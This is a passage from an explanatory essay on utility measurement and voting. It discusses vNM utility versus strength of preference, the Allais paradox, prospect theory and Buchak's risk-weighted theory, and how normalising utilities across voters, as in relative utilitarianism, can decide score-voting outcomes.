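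Someone who doubts that caution is separate from value could describe this choice differently. In vNM utility, a restored park is worth 0.71 to the voter under C and only 0.22 under A, and the reason may simply be that the park matters more when the government is bad. This explanation fits the voter's choices just as well, so the example separates value from caution only if we already know that the park is worth the same under either candidate.

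### Harsanyi on gambling and importance

Abdellaoui and colleagues list the economist John Harsanyi among the few who rejected the standard view. Harsanyi thought the critics had misunderstood why people take risks. Some people enjoy or hate suspense, or think betting is wrong. The vNM axioms exclude such attitudes to the process of gambling. Once we set them aside, Harsanyi argued, a person's willingness to take a risk reflects how much the outcomes matter to that person.

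A lottery ticket shows the appeal of this view. Someone who pays $10 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $5,000 loses $5 on average. Some people would buy the ticket because they love gambling. Someone who finds gambling tedious could still have an excellent reason to buy it if they needed an operation that costs $5,000, had no other way to pay for it and would hardly miss $10. Here vNM utility seems to capture exactly what we want to know, which is how much the operation matters compared with $10.

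So Arrow was too quick to speak of a taste for gambling. But the cautious voter has no feelings about gambling either. If officials drew the lottery overnight and the voter learned only the winner's name in the morning, the voter would still prefer B for certain to the lottery at odds of 60 to 40. This voter accepts a lower average value to avoid the worst result, which is not an attitude to the process or, apparently, a judgement about how much better A is than B. Harsanyi has to assume that no such third factor exists.

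He could reply that a voter who goes to such lengths to avoid C evidently finds avoiding C more important than getting A. That is true in a sense of "importance" that includes the voter's caution, so a critic who thinks that vNM utility combines value with caution can agree.

The voter's other choices may also help us tell which description is better. Suppose the voter shows the same pattern when choosing jobs, holidays and medical treatments, always demanding about a 71% chance of the best result before giving up one that seems halfway between best and worst. It would be a strange coincidence if the lower step mattered 2.4 times as much as the upper one in every case, so a general attitude to risk would explain the pattern better. If the pattern appeared only for this election, Harsanyi's explanation would be more plausible. This test relies on the voter's own sense of what is halfway. Experimenters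 have tried to compare such judgments with lottery choices, mostly using sums of money.

### Bernoulli's hypothesis

The philosopher John Broome considered a different defence in his 1991 book *Weighing Goods*. Under what he called Bernoulli's hypothesis, one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected amount of good is at least as great. If this is true, a rational person who wants what is good for them is neutral to risk about good. They may still turn down gambles for money, as the person in Bernoulli's example did. But if the riskless values in the table are amounts of good, the cautious voter is mistaken to prefer B, which has a value of 0.5, to a 60% chance of A, which has an expected value of 0.6.

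The four axioms don't support this criticism, because the cautious voter satisfies them all. An appeal to averages doesn't support it either. If the voter faced 100 independent choices like this one, taking the lottery every time would almost certainly produce more good than taking B every time, with only about a 2% chance of producing less. But a voter who takes the square root of the total good would also accept the whole series, so accepting the series doesn't show that the voter should accept a single lottery.

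A better argument is that an election is only one part of a person's life. Suppose the rest of the cautious voter's life contains 100 units of value, and the election adds 1, 0.5 or 0. The voter should presumably take the square root of the total. The square roots of 101, 100.5 and 100 are 10.050, 10.025 and 10, so if we rescale them to run from 0 to 1, B's utility is 0.501. When the stakes are small, then, caution about one's life as a whole has almost no effect on the utilities, and vNM utility nearly agrees with riskless value. This gives some support to using lottery questions in a municipal election. The argument is weaker when one candidate might start a war, and it assumes that value adds up over a life.

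Broome's own case for the hypothesis depends more on what we mean by an amount of good. In a later passage, quoted in Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Broome observes that utilitarians need a concept of how much better one thing is than another, and he doubts that we have a clear intuitive one. But we do weigh good things against each other. Perhaps calling a gain and a loss equal just means that the gain in one of two equally likely cases would exactly make up for the loss in the other. If so, Bernoulli's hypothesis is close to true by definition, and the cautious voter was wrong to put B at 0.5.

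Broome's argument works only if weighing under risk has a better claim than other kinds of weighing to fix the meaning of "how much better". People also weigh good and bad periods of time. The cautious voter might think that a year under A followed by a year under C is exactly as good as two years under B. That puts B at 0.5 again, if the order of the years doesn't matter and nothing carries over from one to the next. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that economists use cardinal utility for choices over time as well as for choices under risk, and that most economists don't equate the two utilities. Broome needs a reason to expect the two to agree, or a reason to prefer the one based on risk.

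The hypothesis is also hard to apply to elections, because it concerns what is good for a person. Voters may support a candidate who would raise their taxes if they think the country would be better off under that candidate. We could restate the hypothesis in terms of whatever the voter cares about, but a score would then no longer measure the amount of good for the voter.

### Whether a separate quantity exists

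Harsanyi used vNM utility in a theorem about adding up people's welfare. Greaves defends him by denying that his critics have in mind a definite quantity other than vNM utility. In her analogy, workers carry cube-shaped parcels through doorways of various widths, and one asks whether a parcel twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the width, but if it means twice the volume, a doorway about 26% wider is enough. Everyone agrees which parcels are bigger, but the ordinary use of "big" doesn't settle what "twice as big" means.

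Greaves thinks that talk about well-being was similarly imprecise before decision theory. People could say which life was better, and they also made claims that require a cardinal scale, such as that $100 does more for someone very poor than for someone comfortably off. But several scales are consistent with everything they said. If Greaves is right, we may choose the vNM scale, as a physicist may decide that "mass" will mean mass at rest. This choice only makes "well-being" more precise, so Harsanyi wasn't confusing one known quantity with another.

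It would be easier to resist this if critics could say what the other scale is. Greaves knows of only three attempts to define one without starting from vNM utility:

- If well-being is happiness, and a person can be in only finitely many distinguishable states of happiness between any two given ones, we can count the steps from one state to another. Greaves points out that the Borda count rests on the same basic idea.
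- Happiness may depend on some physical quantity in the brain, such as how often certain neurons fire, and we could use that quantity as the scale.
- If well-being has several independent parts, we can measure each by what a person would trade for it, as with the park.

Each is open to doubt. A particular weakness of counting steps is that there could be many tiny steps between two very happy states and few between two miserable ones, even though the second difference matters far more. The Borda count can go wrong in the same way. If three nearly identical candidates stand between A and B, B falls four places behind A, however small the difference between A and B. The vNM scale comes from judgements about which risks are worth taking, so it must have some connection with how much a difference matters. Greaves credits this point to the economist William Vickrey and counts it as a reason to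 prefer the vNM scale to a physical one.

This is a good reply to a critic who offers no alternative to vNM utility, but it is less convincing against the cautious voter, who says that B is exactly halfway and still turns down a 60% chance of A. Greaves would ask what gives "halfway" a definite meaning. She warns that introspection isn't enough, since someone could claim to know by introspection whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", a word she made up. But "halfway" is not a made-up word, and if people gave steady answers to questions about exchanges, if these answers agreed with the trade-offs they made over parks and years, and if only their lottery choices differed, it would be hard to claim that they had nothing definite in mind. So Greaves must assume that people's riskless judgements are too few or too inconsistent to single out a scale, and whether they are is partly a question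 of fact.

In *Welfare vs. Utility*, Dietrich (2025) argues that we can measure welfare separately from vNM utility using only ordinal evidence, such as people's choices or their reports of which situation is better for them. Under working hypotheses he considers natural, the resulting measure differs from vNM utility, which combines welfare with people's attitude to risk in welfare. Someone who shares Greaves's view can reject these hypotheses, but can no longer say that nobody has proposed a definite alternative.

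One can still reasonably define strength of preference by lottery choices, which makes premise 2 true. By this definition, if both of our voters give B a 7, they prefer B to C equally strongly. A supporter of score voting who adds up such scores and says that the total reflects how strongly people feel should therefore be ready to explain that a cautious person's caution counts as part of the feeling.

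## Lottery choices that break the axioms

The cautious voter satisfied all four axioms even while turning down gambles that looked good on average, so lottery questions gave that voter one definite set of utilities. Many people choose in ways that no set of utilities can represent. How much we can still measure depends on which axiom they break. A voter who breaks continuity or completeness still has utilities in a weaker sense. Breaking independence is a more serious problem, because we relied on that axiom whenever we turned a tipping point into a score.

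### The Allais choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais devised two pairs of gambles that many people answer in a way the theorem rules out. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, presents them as bets on a random whole number from 1 to 100. These are the usual prizes:

| | 1 | 2 to 11 | 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gamble | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second gamble | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
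| Third gamble | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Fourth gamble | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Most people prefer the first gamble to the second, because they don't want to risk a certain million. Most also prefer the fourth to the third, because a 10% chance seems hardly worse than an 11% chance and the prize is five times as large.

The first and second gambles have the same last column, as do the third and fourth, so by independence that column shouldn't affect either choice. Without it, the third gamble is the same as the first, and the fourth is the same as the second. Someone who prefers the first gamble to the second should therefore prefer the third to the fourth.

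The algebra leads to the same conclusion. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of the three prizes. Preferring the first gamble to the second means that

u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0), so 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

Preferring the fourth to the third means that

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0), so 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

These can't both be true, whatever the three utilities are.

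Suppose the prizes are candidates A, B and C, with A's utility set at 1 and C's at 0. For a voter with the Allais preferences, B's utility would have to be above 10/11 (about 0.91) to explain the first choice and below 10/11 to explain the second. This conflict alone would hardly affect the ballot, since the voter could give B a 9 out of 10. But the usual psychological explanation of the Allais choices implies that scores can be off by much more.

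### Weighing a 70% chance as 53%

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained these choices with prospect theory, which they published in 1979 and revised in 1992. In this theory people don't take probabilities at face value. If a lottery gives x with probability p and something worse, y, otherwise, its value is

w(p)·u(x) + (1 − w(p))·u(y),

where w(p) is the weight the person gives to the probability p. Chung, Glimcher and Tymula (2019), in *An Experimental Comparison of Risky and Riskless Choice*, use Tversky and Kahneman's formula for it:

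w(p) = p^δ / [p^δ + (1 − p)^δ]^(1/δ).

If δ is 1, the weights equal the probabilities and we are back to expected utility. Tversky and Kahneman's estimate for gains was 0.61, which gives these weights:

| Probability | 10% | 11% | 40% | 50% | 70% | 99% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 1 |

Going from 99% to 100% adds 0.09 to the weight, while going from 10% to 11% adds only 0.01. This is why a certain million is so attractive in the first pair of gambles and one extra percentage point matters so little in the second. In the 1992 version of the theory, the second gamble gives the best outcome a weight of w(0.10) and the middle one a weight of w(0.99) − w(0.10). With the weights above, anyone whose utility for the middle outcome is between about 0.68 and 0.95 will make both Allais choices.

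Earlier, we inferred utilities of 0.7 for B and 0.4 for D from a voter who was indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A, and between D and a 40% chance of A, with C otherwise in both cases. If the voter weighs probabilities as in the table, the right utilities are 0.53 and 0.37. We had concluded that the gap between D and C (0.4) was larger than the gap between A and B (0.3), but the corrected gaps are 0.37 and 0.47, so the gap between A and B is larger. The coin-toss test doesn't reveal the mistake. An even chance of D or B is worth 0.44 to this voter and an even chance of A or C is worth 0.42, so the voter chooses the first lottery, which seems to confirm that the gap between D and C is larger.

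Suppose we instead ask the voter what chance of A, with D otherwise, would be as good as B. The voter will say about 20%. If we accept that answer and still use 0.4 for D, B's utility is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52. So B gets 7 out of 10 by the first method and 5 by the second, although the voter's opinion of B hasn't changed. As with the cautious voter, that difference could decide the three-voter election.

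Real people's choices show such discrepancies too. *Resolving inconsistencies in utility measurement under risk* (2007) compared five methods of measuring utility with gambles and found clear violations of expected utility. Researchers disagree about the cause. The 1992 theory requires the weight on an outcome to depend on its rank among the possible outcomes, but *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice* concluded from experiments that it doesn't. If the theory is correct, those experiments imply that w is a straight line for probabilities from 0 to 0.9, so a 70% chance would weigh seven times as much as a 10% chance. In the table it weighs less than three times as much. Critics reply that the experiments used complicated gambles with too little at stake.

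### Comparing lottery utilities with strength of preference

If probability weighting explains why lottery utilities differ from people's direct judgements of how strongly they prefer things, correcting for it should make the two match.

Early experiments made no such correction and generally found that the two scales differed. Fleisher's *A New Measure of Attitude Towards Risk* (1985) reviews several of them, including one on choosing jobs in which the scales differed for 30 of 43 people. Keller found them the same in only 3 of 29 cases. Smidts's *The relationship between risk attitude and strength of preference* (1997) studied how 253 farmers dealt with uncertain prices and also found that the scales differed. Unlike the cautious voter, most of the farmers took more risk than their strength of preference would suggest. A farmer's attitude in one year also poorly predicted the same farmer's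 attitude the next year.

Fleisher describes a 1983 experiment by Roman Krzysztofowicz that is especially relevant to voting, although it had only six participants. All were experts on water resources, deciding how much water a reservoir should plan to release when the supply was uncertain. Krzysztofowicz measured each expert's strength of preference for different amounts of water, then measured utility in two scenarios, one where the reservoir had announced a small release because the forecast was low, and one where it had announced a large release because the forecast was high. Relative to their strength of preference, three experts had the same attitude to risk in both scenarios, while the other three switched between avoiding risk and seeking it.

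Fleisher suspects that this was partly an effect of framing. After a low forecast, most amounts of water look like gains, and after a high one they look like losses. People tend to avoid risks with gains and seek them with losses. Similarly, a voter who expects C to win may see B as a gain, while one who expects A to win may see B as a loss. If so, the tipping point for B could move with the opinion polls even if the voter's view of the candidates stayed the same.

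Abdellaoui and his co-authors point out that these early studies all assumed expected utility when they calculated utilities from gambles. One 1983 study had found that the utilities from different gamble-based methods differed from each other about as much as they differed from direct judgements. So Abdellaoui and his colleagues ran an experiment with a method that isn't affected by probability weighting. They tested 50 economics students near Paris and excluded three for erratic answers.

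The method works like this. One gamble offers a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and a two-thirds chance of 2,000. The other offers a one-third chance of x and a two-thirds chance of only 1,000. The experimenter adjusts x until the student finds the gambles equally good, at which point

w(1/3)·[u(x) − u(5,000)] = (1 − w(1/3))·[u(2,000) − u(1,000)].

The experimenter then puts x in place of the 5,000 francs and looks for the next sum. The right-hand side of the equation never changes, so every step is worth the same amount of utility, whatever w(1/3) is. Six steps give a scale from 0 to 1.

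For the direct judgements, the first step was the same as in the gambles. Students then named a sum such that they preferred it to the end of the first step exactly as strongly as they preferred the end of that step to 5,000 francs, and so on up the scale. These are the average sums, in francs:

| Utility | Gambles | Direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 1/6 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2/6 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
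| 3/6 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
| 4/6 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5/6 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 1 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. The students might have used the same mental shortcut for both kinds of question, so the researchers also gave 34 of them more conventional gambles. In one, students named the sure sum they considered as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of their own top sum from the first method and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average answer was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, that sum should have a utility of 2/3, but the other two methods assign this utility to 18,000 or 19,000 francs. Earlier research suggests that people weigh a two-thirds chance as about 0.51. The other methods assign a utility of 0.51 to about 14,500 or 15,300 francs, much closer to the students' average answer. After this correction, the differences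 between the methods were no longer significant.

This result is encouraging for anyone who wants a score to reflect both lottery choices and strength of preference, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds. At the top of the scale, the direct judgements were 12% higher than the sums from the gambles, and with only 47 people whose answers varied widely, a real difference of that size could easily fail to reach significance. The agreement is between group averages, and tests on individual students were inconclusive. The money was also hypothetical, and the correction applied the same average weight to everyone instead of measuring each student's own.

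Abdellaoui and colleagues cite an earlier study of health outcomes as support, but in that study, *The Discrepancy between Risky and Riskless Utilities*, Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999) found in a test with eight people that correcting for probability weighting was not enough to make the two scales match. The scales matched only in a test with seven people, when the researchers also made sure that both kinds of question presented the outcomes as gains or losses in the same way.

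In a later experiment, Chung and her co-authors had 60 people choose between bundles of drinks and snacks, and one randomly chosen decision was carried out with real goods. A riskless question might offer four boxes of milk and four chocolates, or one box and seven chocolates. A risky one might offer a 40% chance of four chocolates or a 10% chance of seven, with a box of milk either way. Chung's team estimated how quickly each person's utility levelled off in each kind of choice and found almost no relation between the two estimates. The correlations were 0.18 for gains and 0.12 for losses, and neither was significantly different from zero.

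This contradicts the French result less directly than it seems to. Trade-offs between milk and chocolate show how people rank bundles of the two, but many different utility scales fit the same ranking. The trade-offs determine the utility gaps between bundles only if each good adds to a person's satisfaction independently of the other, which is the assumption we needed in the park example.

Their estimates also show why we can't use one average curve to correct every voter's score. They estimated δ at 0.61 for losses, the same as Tversky and Kahneman's figure for gains, and at 1.29 for gains, with a wide margin of error. A 70% chance has a weight of 0.53 if δ is 0.61 and 0.72 if δ is 1.29. The method with equal steps avoids this problem for money because the experimenter can always adjust the sum, but a ballot with four candidates may not include one who is exactly one step better than B.

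### Whether breaking independence is irrational

Defenders can reply that the axioms describe how people should choose, not how they actually do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* accepts that expected utility theory often predicts choices badly, but points out that this doesn't settle whether people should follow it.

We can apply the usual two-stage defence of independence to the Allais voter. In the second pair, there is an 89% chance that C takes office whichever option the voter picks. Otherwise, the voter gets either B for certain or a lottery with ten chances in eleven of A and one in eleven of C. The first pair is the same, except that B takes office in the 89% of cases. If the voter can wait for the result of the first stage before choosing, the remaining choice is the same in both pairs. A voter who would then take B will regret having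 planned to gamble in the second pair, and one who would gamble will regret having planned to take B in the first.

This is a good reason for the voter to reconsider, but it doesn't determine what to put on the ballot. The voter could become consistent by giving up either choice, and B's utility would be below 10/11 if they gave up the first and above 10/11 if they gave up the second. According to the norm, the voter ought to have a definite utility for B, but it doesn't follow that they already have one.

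The philosopher Lara Buchak denies that the voter has made a mistake. In *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak argues that expected utility theory demands too much because it considers only the "local" properties of a gamble, meaning each outcome and its probability. People also care about the gamble as a whole, for instance about how bad the worst possible result is. Buchak allows for this by adding a risk function r to the usual probabilities and utilities. We start with the utility of the worst outcome. To this we add the improvement from the worst outcome to the next worst, multiplied by r of the chance of doing at least that well, and so on up to the best. For a lottery over A, B and C, with C at 0 and A at 1, the value is

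u(B)·r(chance of A or B) + (1 − u(B))·r(chance of A).

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility, as *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains. A voter with r(p) = p² gives less weight to unlikely improvements, and will make both Allais choices if B's utility is between about 0.33 and 0.83. If such a voter is indifferent at 70%, B's utility is 0.49.

The mathematics is nearly the same as in prospect theory, but the interpretation differs. If probability weighting is a mistake, we should correct for it. On Buchak's view, the voter's choices need no correction, but we still have to separate the utilities from the attitude to risk, and one tipping point per candidate isn't enough to do that.

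Buchak's theory also gives another way to describe the cautious voter, who felt that B was halfway between C and A but needed a 71% chance of A to give B up. We explained this with a vNM utility of 0.71 for B. We could instead give B a utility of 0.5 and the voter the risk function p², since 0.71² is about 0.5. This time we can use lottery choices to test which description is right. Under the first, the voter finds an even chance of A or B as good as an 85% chance of A, with C otherwise. Under the second, the equivalent chance of A is 79%. If the voter says 79%, utility matches felt strength of preference after all, and the risk function accounts for the caution. In that case, the 0.71 we get from the usual question is not the voter's utility for B.

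A defender of expected utility can try to explain the Allais choices by describing the outcomes in more detail. Perhaps getting C after turning down a guaranteed B is worse than getting C otherwise, because the voter will feel responsible. That removes the contradiction, but C then has one utility in the first pair of gambles and another in the second, and the voter can give C only one score on the ballot.

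Buchak's approach has a similar problem, because no candidate is a certain outcome. Suppose B's time in office is equally likely to go well, with a utility of 0.9, or badly, with a utility of 0.1. Under expected utility, B is worth 0.5 whether we treat B as one outcome or two. With the risk function p², B is worth 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3 if we treat the two possibilities separately. So the voter's score for B depends on how far into the future we follow the consequences.

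### A child's life against one cent

Jobst gives an example in which most people would seem to break continuity. The three possible outcomes are that your only child is shot dead, that you receive one cent, and that nothing happens. If your preferences are continuous, there must be some nonzero chance of your child's death that you would accept for a cent. Jobst expects no rational person to have such preferences.

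Jobst represents the refusal with utilities of −9,999,999,999 for the death, 0 for nothing and an infinitesimal for the cent. No ordinary positive probability of the death is small enough for an infinitesimal gain to make up for it. We can still compare such numbers and average them using probabilities, so expected utility works much as before, but we lose the ordinary ratio between gaps. The cent is better than nothing, but the improvement isn't any positive fraction of the value of the child's life.

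We may not need infinitesimals to explain this refusal. If the cent were worth 1 on the same scale, you should still refuse whenever the chance of the death was above about one in ten billion, and few people have a feeling for smaller chances. Parents drive their children to the cinema, which suggests that they will accept a tiny risk of death for a modest benefit. They may reject the cent because it seems monstrous to put a price on the risk, or because the benefit is too small to bother with.

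Whether a gap is infinitesimal or just ten billion times smaller than another hardly matters for a ballot, since a scale from 0 to 99 can't show either. Only a second score, used to break ties, could record the smaller preference.

### Candidates a voter can't compare

Incomplete preferences affect ballots more often, because voters can be torn between two candidates without imagining a disaster. A torn voter's utilities can be lists of numbers, as in Jobst's example below, where I have made the options candidates. We can think of the first number as the voter's judgement of a candidate's economic policy and the second as their judgement of the candidate's foreign policy.

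| Candidate | Utilities | Possible scores from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| X | (2, 2) | 10 |
| V | (2, 1) | between 5 and 10 |
| Y | (0, 2) | between 0 and 10 |
| W | (1, 0) | between 0 and 5 |
| Z | (0, 0) | 0 |

The voter prefers V to W, because V is better from both points of view, but can't rank Y against either. To turn the lists into scores, we have to decide how much weight to give each point of view. If the weights are equal, V gets 7.5 and Y gets 5. If foreign policy gets four fifths of the weight, V gets 6 and Y gets 8. The last column shows the range of scores we can get by varying the weights, as long as both are positive.

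Jobst notes that asking the voter which point of view matters more may not help, since the voter may be just as undecided about that. Whatever the weights, X is best, Z is worst, and V scores 5 points more than W. But the voter's preferences rule out almost no scores for Y. A voter who gives Y a 5 has had to choose weights to fill in the ballot, and might honestly have written an 8 on another day.

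## Comparing and adding utilities across voters

Many voters may satisfy the four axioms and have no trouble comparing candidates. Lottery questions then give each of them one set of utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit. That choice is harmless as long as we look at one voter at a time, but it can decide an election once we add. Take two voters, Maya and Leo:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
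| Maya | 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Leo | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Total | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |

A and C tie. If we double Maya's numbers, the totals for A, B and C become 2, 1.6 and 1, and A wins. If we double Leo's instead, they become 1, 1.1 and 2, and C wins. Neither change affects how either voter would choose between lotteries. Maya still finds B exactly as good as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, and Leo still finds B exactly as good as a 20% chance of C and an 80% chance of A. As Jobst observes, u₁ + u₂, 2u₁ + u₂ and u₁ + 2u₂ are equally good candidates for "the sum" of two voters' utilities.

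The theorem therefore gives each voter their own unit of utility. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, quote Luce and Raiffa's 1957 remark that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to learn how their units are related.

Baccelli (2022), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?*, points out that we can still compare the ratio of one utility gap to another across voters, because rescaling never changes it. Maya places B 70% of the way up from her worst candidate to her best, and Leo places B only 20% of the way up, whatever units we use. But we can't tell from these ratios whether the whole distance between A and C is greater for Maya or for Leo, which we need to know to choose between A and C.

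### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

In 1955 Harsanyi proved that, under certain conditions, a group has to rank its options by adding utilities. Greaves states three premises:

- Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the vNM axioms.
- The group's ranking of lotteries satisfies them too.
- If everyone finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the group. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the group. (This is the Pareto principle in a strong form.)

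It follows that the group ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of vNM utilities, w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ.

We can see why by adding a candidate Z, whom Maya finds exactly as bad as C and Leo finds exactly as bad as A, so that both give Z a 0. Now consider a lottery with a 70% chance of A, a 20% chance of C and a 10% chance of Z. It is worth 0.7 to Maya and 0.2 to Leo, the same as B. Since both are indifferent between B and the lottery, the group must be indifferent too. The group also satisfies the vNM axioms, so it has utilities of its own, which we can call U. If we set U(Z) at 0, then

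U(B) = 0.7·U(A) + 0.2·U(C).

This is a weighted sum of Maya's 0.7 and Leo's 0.2, with weights U(A) and U(C). The same method works for other candidates. U(A) is positive because Maya prefers A to Z and Leo is indifferent between them, and U(C) is positive because Leo prefers C to Z and Maya is indifferent between them.

But U(A) and U(C) are the group's own utilities, and the premises don't determine which is larger, so we can't use the theorem to choose between A and C unless we already know which one the group prefers. The theorem does rule out B, because Maya and Leo would both rather have a 75% chance of A and a 25% chance of C than have B for certain. With any positive weights, at least one of A and C therefore beats B.

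Karni and Weymark (2024) explain in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* that the weights are unique if, for every person, there are two lotteries that only that person ranks differently, as with Maya's preference for A over Z. Even then, they are unique only for the utility numbers we started with. If we double Maya's utilities and halve Maya's weight, the group's ranking stays the same. We can also rescale everyone's utilities until every weight is 1, so we can write the result as a plain sum whether or not the group treats people equally. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

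The Pareto premise is also harder to defend when voters disagree about facts. Suppose two voters both support A, one expecting A to raise taxes and the other expecting A to cut them. Their agreement rests on a mistake by at least one of them. Greaves reports an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that people's tastes deserve deference in such cases but their factual beliefs don't. According to Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, Mongin also showed that when people differ in both their probabilities and their tastes, a group can't both respect unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility itself. We avoided this problem by treating "A takes office" as a single outcome with agreed probabilities. When departures from unanimity are small, Harsanyi's conclusion still holds approximately, according to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025),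 and the group's utilities stay close to a weighted sum.

### Giving every voter the same range

The simplest way to choose the weights is zero-one normalisation, which replaces each voter's utility for a candidate x by

s(x) = [u(x) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(worst)].

Because s is a ratio of two gaps, it doesn't depend on the zero and unit we started with. Economists call the method that adds these numbers relative utilitarianism. Score voting becomes the same method if voters use the whole scale and base their scores on their lottery choices. Maya's and Leo's utilities already run from 0 to 1, so A and C tie under this method.

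Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, derived the rule from weakened versions of Arrow's conditions. A page on the Center for Range Voting's website, *Trying to understand Dhillon & Mertens's characterization of (normalized) range voting* (2010), paraphrases their seven axioms, though its writer had to guess at the exact content of the last one:

- Exchanging the voters' preferences among the voters changes nothing.
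- If all voters are indifferent between all the candidates, so is the group.
- The group is not always indifferent.
- If all voters but one are indifferent, the group doesn't always oppose the remaining voter.
- Suppose every voter finds a candidate exactly as good as some lottery over the others, and it is the same lottery for everyone. Removing that candidate doesn't change the ranking of the others.
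- When a voter who was indifferent to everything acquires preferences, the group's ranking may respond only in certain ways (monotonicity).
- If one voter's opinions gradually approach a limit, the group's ranking doesn't jump when they reach it, except perhaps to complete indifference (continuity).

With at least three voters and five candidates, relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies all seven axioms, apart from special cases such as voters with exactly opposed preferences. The axiom about removing a candidate replaces Arrow's independence condition. Dhillon and Mertens say the main change is dropping Arrow's requirement that the group ignore how intense people's preferences are.

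They concluded that one can escape Arrow's theorem without assuming that utilities are comparable between people. Baccelli agrees in a narrow sense but argues that the rule makes comparisons anyway, because it uses ratios of utility gaps, which can be compared across voters whatever units each voter's utilities are in. Marchant, in *Utilitarianism without individual utilities*, makes a similar point about every rule that adds vNM utilities and treats voters alike. If two voters have the same lottery preferences, such a rule counts the gap between A and B equally for both, even though one of them may gain far more from A.

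Treating voters alike doesn't require zero-one normalisation either. Marchant mentions an alternative scale that runs from 0 to the number of levels the voter distinguishes. Someone who sorts ten candidates into acceptable and unacceptable would get a scale from 0 to 2, and someone who ranks all ten without ties would get one from 0 to 10. This gives more influence to voters who distinguish more levels, which seems hard to justify, but it doesn't favour any voter or candidate because of who they are.

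Karni and Weymark fill the gap in Harsanyi's theorem more openly, with an axiom about conflicts between two people. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference in s. If two people have opposite preferences of equal strength between two lotteries, and everybody else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. Maya prefers A to C by 1 and Leo prefers C to A by 1, so U(A) equals U(C) and both voters get the same weight.

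They call their measure a normative judgement and don't claim to have discovered that Maya and Leo feel equally strongly. They acknowledge that it treats people as having the same capacity for well-being "even if they do not". Their position follows Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that the postulate of equal capacity rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration".

The principle has a clear drawback. Suppose C would deport Maya, while Leo merely likes C's plans for parking. Zero-one normalisation counts Maya's preference for A over C and Leo's preference for C over A as equally strong, because both are preferences between a favourite and a least favourite. Anyone who objects that Maya's preference is obviously stronger is making the very comparison between voters that the rule was designed to avoid.

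### A candidate nobody wants

Zero-one normalisation also makes each voter's unit depend on who is running. Suppose Rosa prefers A to B, Tom prefers B to A, and nobody else is standing. Each gives one candidate 1 and the other 0, so A and B tie. Then D enters the race. Rosa thinks D far worse than both A and B, and Tom thinks D exactly as bad as A:

| | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
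| Tom | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |

B now wins by 1.9 to 1. Rosa still prefers A to B, but her preference now counts for 0.1 instead of 1. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (2024) traces this problem to Arrow, whose example with x, y and z appears earlier.

The result doesn't violate the axiom about removing candidates, because Rosa doesn't regard D as equivalent to any lottery between A and B. This fact is also the best defence of the result. Before D entered, we knew only that Rosa preferred A to B. Now we also know that she finds the difference between A and B small compared with how much worse she finds D, and it seems reasonable to use that information.

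Peitler and Schlag support this defence with an example from David Pearce. We must choose between x and y for five kindergarten children. Four of them get 1,001 toys each under x and 1,000 under y. The fifth has a fatal illness, and is cured under y but dies a long and terrifying death under x. If we normalise over x and y alone, x wins by 4 to 1. If we also include alternatives in which each of the other children dies, an extra toy is worth almost nothing on their scales, and y wins. These alternatives can help us compare x and y even if they aren't available. Arrow himself later allowed that irrelevant alternatives may be useful because "they may permit empirically meaningful interpersonal comparisons", as Baccelli quotes him.

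Peitler and Schlag show that we can normalise voters' utilities over the available options or over all possible options, and each choice gives up a different part of what Arrow wanted. If we use the available options, the group can ignore opinions about unavailable ones, but its ranking of A and B may change when another option is added. If we use all possible options, the ranking of A and B stays the same whichever options are available, but it depends on what voters think of the unavailable ones.

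Neither choice suits an election well. If we use only the available options, B's supporters have a reason to nominate D. If we use all possible options, we have to decide who counts as a possible president. If voters decide this themselves, those who can imagine a monstrous president will put the real candidates close together and have less influence than voters whose worst case is milder. Peitler and Schlag raise a related worry that a planner free to choose the relevant options could justify nearly any decision.

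*Quantifying Inefficiency* describes a measure that normalises utilities after excluding any option that is worse than another for some people and better for no one. That removes D from the scale, and A and B tie again. But D returns to the scale if even one voter likes D best, and that voter may well be D. Removing D also discards what we learned about Rosa.

### Other common units

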